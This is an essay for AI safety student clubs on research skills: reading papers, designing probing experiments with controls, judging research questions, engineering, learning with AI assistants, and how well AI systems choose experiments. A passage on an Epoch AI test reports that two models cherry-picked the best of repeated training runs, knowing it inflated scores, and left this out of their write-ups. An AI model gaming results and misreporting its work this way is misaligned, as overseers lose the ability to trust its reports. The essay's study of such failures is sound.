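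The best-known attempt to teach the whole skill is CREATE, which Hoskins and colleagues developed for biology students. The letters stand for consider, read, elucidate the hypothesis, analyse and interpret the data, and think of the next experiment. *Teaching the process of science with primary literature* describes instructors handing out a paper in pieces, at first without its title, authors or abstract, so that students interpret the data before they see the paper's conclusions. In the course described in *Using primary literature on SARS‐CoV‐2 to promote student learning about evolution*, students read a different section for each class. They start with the introduction and map its main ideas, labelling each link with a verb.

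*Critical Analysis of Primary Literature in a Master's-Level Class* lists several studies in which courses built on reading papers improved students' critical thinking and research skills. One of them, Segura-Totten and Dalman (2013), also compared CREATE with a more traditional way of analysing papers and found no advantage for CREATE. In *Integrating Primary Literature in a Lecture Course*, Beck (2019) tried a modified version of CREATE and did not find the changes in students' beliefs about science that earlier studies had reported. The time students spend working through data may therefore matter more than the particular method. A club can adopt the part of CREATE that needs no extra resources, which is hiding the conclusions at first, as in the session on the debate paper.

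Safety students need to be able to check papers themselves because they can't assume that somebody else has. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external adversarial test of its central claim. This was a small pilot with a single coder, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, though that would still be low.

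### Designing experiments

In *A card-sorting tool to measure expert versus novice thinking in scientific research*, faculty and postdocs were more likely than students to group research principles by their deep features. For example, a beginner might pair two studies because both involve language models, while a researcher might pair one of them with a drug trial because neither has a proper comparison group. Students who notice only an experiment's surface features can copy those and leave out the part that made it work.

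Suppose a student wants to know whether GPT-2 represents which nouns name living things. They choose 200 nouns, half living ("fox", "nurse") and half not ("chair", "kettle"), and write 20 sentences for each. For every sentence, they record the 768 numbers one layer produces at the noun. They then train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to sort these into living and non-living. After training on 3,000 randomly chosen sentences, the probe gets 96% of the other 1,000 right, and the student concludes that GPT-2 represents whether something is alive.

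The random split put nearly every noun in both sets. The probe could have learned 200 separate facts, such as "these numbers mean fox, and fox goes in the first pile", without using anything that foxes and nurses have in common. A linear probe with 768 inputs has more than enough capacity for this, because it can fit any labels on up to 769 points unless the points line up in a special way.

A control task would have revealed the problem. The student tosses a coin for each noun and uses the result as its label in all 20 sentences, so "fox" might be heads and "nurse" tails. GPT-2 can't have learned these labels, because the student has just made them up. If the same kind of probe gets 93% of them right, recognising individual nouns could explain nearly all of the original 96%. Probing researchers have used controls like this since at least 2019.

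The student fixes the experiment by splitting the data by noun, training the probes on 150 nouns and testing them on the other 50. The coin-toss probe should now score about 50%, because the first 150 tosses don't predict the rest. If the probe for living things scores 88%, it has learned something that living things share.

The result is also less certain than it looks. The 1,000 test sentences contain only 50 nouns, and the probe will tend to get all the sentences with a given noun, such as "kettle", right or all of them wrong. The margin of error is therefore closer to the 9 percentage points expected from 50 independent trials than to the 2 points expected from 1,000.

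Even a solid 88% shows only that the information is present, as in the example of component 12. To test whether the model uses it, the student could take a sentence that begins "The kettle," and shift the model's numbers in the direction the probe associates with life. If this makes "who" more likely as the next word and "which" less likely, the model probably uses that information. A shift of the same size in a random direction should not have this effect.

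These repairs are not hard to program, but it is hard to suspect a result that looks good. Before running an experiment, students can write down the most boring explanation for a good result and what else would be true if that explanation were correct. Here, the explanation would be that the probe is memorising nouns, in which case it would fail on new ones.

Experienced researchers are also suspicious of small improvements. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experts to work on machine-learning problems. The strongest began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than that variation. The experts also typically changed one thing at a time. A club could require every project to measure the variation between runs, because this only involves running the same code several times.

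### Choosing questions

*TastyBench* divides research taste into strategic taste, which is choosing a problem, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. The probe experiment was a tactical failure. A strategic failure is harder to spot because the experiment can work even when nobody needed the answer.

Experts disagree about which questions are good, so students can't simply learn the right answers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score model-written research proposals. Four researchers judged each set alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussion. It was 68% afterwards, counting only judgements that people felt strongly about. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because somebody had misread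 the proposal.

The procedure would suit a club. Four members could each score six project ideas alone, argue in pairs and score them again, then ask a mentor to score the same six, which would take perhaps half an hour. If the mentor disagrees with all four members, the reason is probably worth hearing. If the members disagree with one another, they should first check that they all understood the proposal the same way.

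### Engineering beyond the exercises

The former teaching assistant who proposed replacing ARENA's exercises with research sprints listed practical skills that, in their view, the course barely covers. These include tuning the training settings and preparing data, both of which the notebooks mostly do for students. The list also includes telling whether the settings are causing a problem, choosing a GPU (the kind of chip that trains neural networks), and managing a cluster of machines.

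A student can pass every exercise and still get stuck when they train a model of their own and the error stops falling. The cause could be the settings, the data or a bug, and the student has no test to tell which. A good first step is to train on only ten examples. A working program can memorise ten examples, so if the error doesn't approach zero, there is probably a bug or a badly wrong setting. If the error does approach zero, the student can try three or four learning rates (how far each step adjusts the network's numbers), keeping everything else fixed. They should also read 50 random training examples, which often turns up duplicates, empty entries or wrong labels.

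Choosing hardware is mostly arithmetic. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB of memory to load at 2 bytes per parameter. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer also stores the corrections to each parameter and their running averages. Training the same model therefore takes about 112 GB, more than the 80 GB on an H100, a common research GPU. The student must then use several GPUs, pick a smaller model, or train only a small set of added parameters. Jaffe and Sherburn priced an H100 at $2.50 an hour, so a 40-hour project on one GPU would cost $100.

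AI assistants are shrinking this gap quickly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants tried to speed up a training script using either the newer Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot covered one task with a clear measure of success, and it did not compare either assistant with unassisted work. Still, a club with a small budget might get more from paying for a better assistant than from adding a lecture on clusters.

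### Writing, older work and relevance to safety

In a first write-up, students often describe the project in the order it happened, put the main result near the end, and leave out the failed attempts. Published papers have related problems. In Navaie's pilot, nine of the ten alignment papers discussed their limitations or remaining risks, but only one met the standard for transparency and only one met the standard for complete reporting. Students who learn to write by imitating papers will learn to include a limitations section but may still leave out what a reader needs to check the work.

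A club can test a write-up by asking a member who was not on the project to redo the central result from it, without talking to the team. Any question that member would need to ask points to a detail the write-up left out. For the probe experiment, the first question would probably be how the student split the data.

Students who read only recent papers can also spend a month on a question that researchers settled years ago, or miss a standard control such as the coin toss. A short literature review can help prevent this. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of their experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading the relevant literature before starting a task, even though all had worked on closely related problems. A student with less background will probably need at least as much time. Half a day of searching and a one-page summary would be a reasonable entry requirement for any project longer than a week.

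Explaining why a result matters for safety is a separate skill. Navaie argues that most AI research tries to show what a system can do on average, whereas alignment research has to show what it will not do even in the worst case. Students who learned machine learning in ordinary courses will tend to report average performance.

Suppose a student builds a detector for deceptive statements by an AI system and tests it on 1,000 of them. It catches 950, or 95%. But 45 of the statements deceive by leaving something out, and the detector catches only 5 of these, or 11%, so a model that deceives by omission would usually get past it. Most machine-learning courses would treat the 95% as the result, but the 11% is the more useful finding for safety, and the next experiment should be about omissions.

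Mentors can teach this by asking who would act differently depending on the result. A student can examine an answer like "A company could use the detector to monitor its model," but "It improves our understanding of deception" usually means they haven't thought about the question yet.

### Learning with an AI assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes the best experiment on how much people learn when an AI assistant can write their code. The 52 participants, mostly professional or freelance programmers, all knew Python, but none had used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once.

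Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two short programming tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that could produce the full solution. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with the assistant scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz (roughly 0.7 standard deviations), with the largest gap on questions about finding bugs. People without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think fixing those errors taught them a lot. The assistant also did not save significant time on average, partly because some people spent many minutes writing questions to it.

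Results varied greatly with how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| A question or two, then it wrote the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| It repeatedly fixed or checked the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| It wrote code, then the person asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Requests for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
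| Questions about concepts only | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. Those who asked only about concepts may have been better programmers or more curious. If so, telling everyone to do the same would help less than it appears to in the table. The comparison between AI and no AI does not have this weakness, because people were assigned at random.

The study has other limitations. It lasted about an hour and measured knowledge straight afterwards. Its participants were paid a flat fee to finish quickly, so they had less reason to learn than students in a club. They used an old assistant, GPT-4o in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which need less involvement from the user, to harm learning more.

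The rule that members should write the central function of an exercise by hand helps only if they also work out what to write. People who typed out the assistant's code themselves scored no better than those who pasted it.

A ban on AI would be hard to enforce. In the first pilot, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the second, despite stricter warnings. A club will probably do better to let members use an assistant and then ask them to explain or repair the code without it. Since debugging suffered most in the experiment, the leader could put a mistake into a finished notebook and give pairs 15 minutes to find it.

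### AI systems that choose experiments

*TasteVal* is evidence against at least half of the advice, standard until recently, that AI would take over the coding and people would keep the research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and human experts the same eight problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The person or model being tested only described experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on one H100.

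The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each problem, meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At least two experts tried each problem, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. An attempt cost about $280 with the model and $9,100 with a person.

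This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Another year at that rate would bring it to about 37 times the human level. The quality of the final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months.

The models had weaknesses that a student would recognise. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real, and it often changed several things at once. An earlier model, Opus 5.0, was about half as efficient when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, though that is too few to be sure of the drop. None of the 540 model submissions they classified, and none of the human ones, contained a really new component.

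*TasteVal* also supplied the problems, so it measured tactical taste, not strategic taste. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a research group, that left more to the models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one they had not seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

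Both models also reran nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, and they wrote in their transcripts that this would inflate the results. If scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method has no effect. The models' write-ups barely mentioned the reruns or left them out, so researchers had to check every result.

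The two studies are compatible. A model can be very good at improving a known kind of solution when it gets a quick, clear score, and still fail to invent a new method. *TasteVal*'s best model was also newer than the two that failed Epoch AI's test. Newer models did better on that test too, but they had probably seen the human method in their training data, so their scores don't show whether they could have invented it. In the two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents did all the engineering for questions from unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected the results.

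It is less clear whether models are worse at choosing questions or methods. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *TASTE* also suggests that models are weaker at choosing questions. Fable 5 agreed with safety researchers' preferences on 60% of pairs of proposals, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers, though with only 92 pairs the margin of error is about 10 points. In contrast, *IdeaTaste* (2026) found, across more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science, that models came closer to human researchers in finding directions than in turning them into concrete approaches. One reason may be that *IdeaTaste* scores proposals partly by how well they match papers that people later wrote, so a good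 approach that nobody pursued would count against the model.

### What is still worth practising

One conclusion is that students should leave experiments to AI and spend their time choosing questions. *TasteVal* and the political science result support this. A student can now test five questions in the time one used to take, and learn whether each answer was worth having. But someone who has never designed an experiment will find it hard to tell which questions an experiment can answer.

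Others will conclude that students should still learn to design and check experiments themselves, because AI systems make mistakes and sometimes present them as successes. Owen and Bye's account is good evidence for this, and Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggests that people who let an assistant do the work become worse at finding its errors. The argument depends on people checking work better than another AI system would. They do seem better at catching some mistakes now, such as treating random variation as progress, but a developer could probably train a model to catch that one by repeating its runs.

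A third view is that students shouldn't plan around any skill that supposedly only humans have. Someone who starts an introductory fellowship today may not apply for a research job for two years, and two years ago models were far behind the experts on *TasteVal*'s problems. Choosing questions may remain a human skill for longer, because slow feedback makes it hard for students to learn and hard to train models to do.

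Checking results is probably the best skill to practise first. It is useful whoever designed the experiment, beginners can learn much of it in a few weeks, and it better prepares students to judge research questions later. Learning the commands for a particular cluster is a poor use of a club's time, because an AI assistant can supply them when a project needs them.

A club can also measure where its members' judgment still improves on an AI model's. Before each experiment in a project, the student writes down what they would run next and what result they expect, and an AI model does the same from the same notes. The team runs both experiments when they take little time and compute. Someone who doesn't know who proposed each experiment then judges which one taught the team more. After 20 decisions, the student will have a rough idea of whether to overrule the model, and on which kinds of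 decisions. The club should repeat the comparison every semester with the newest model.
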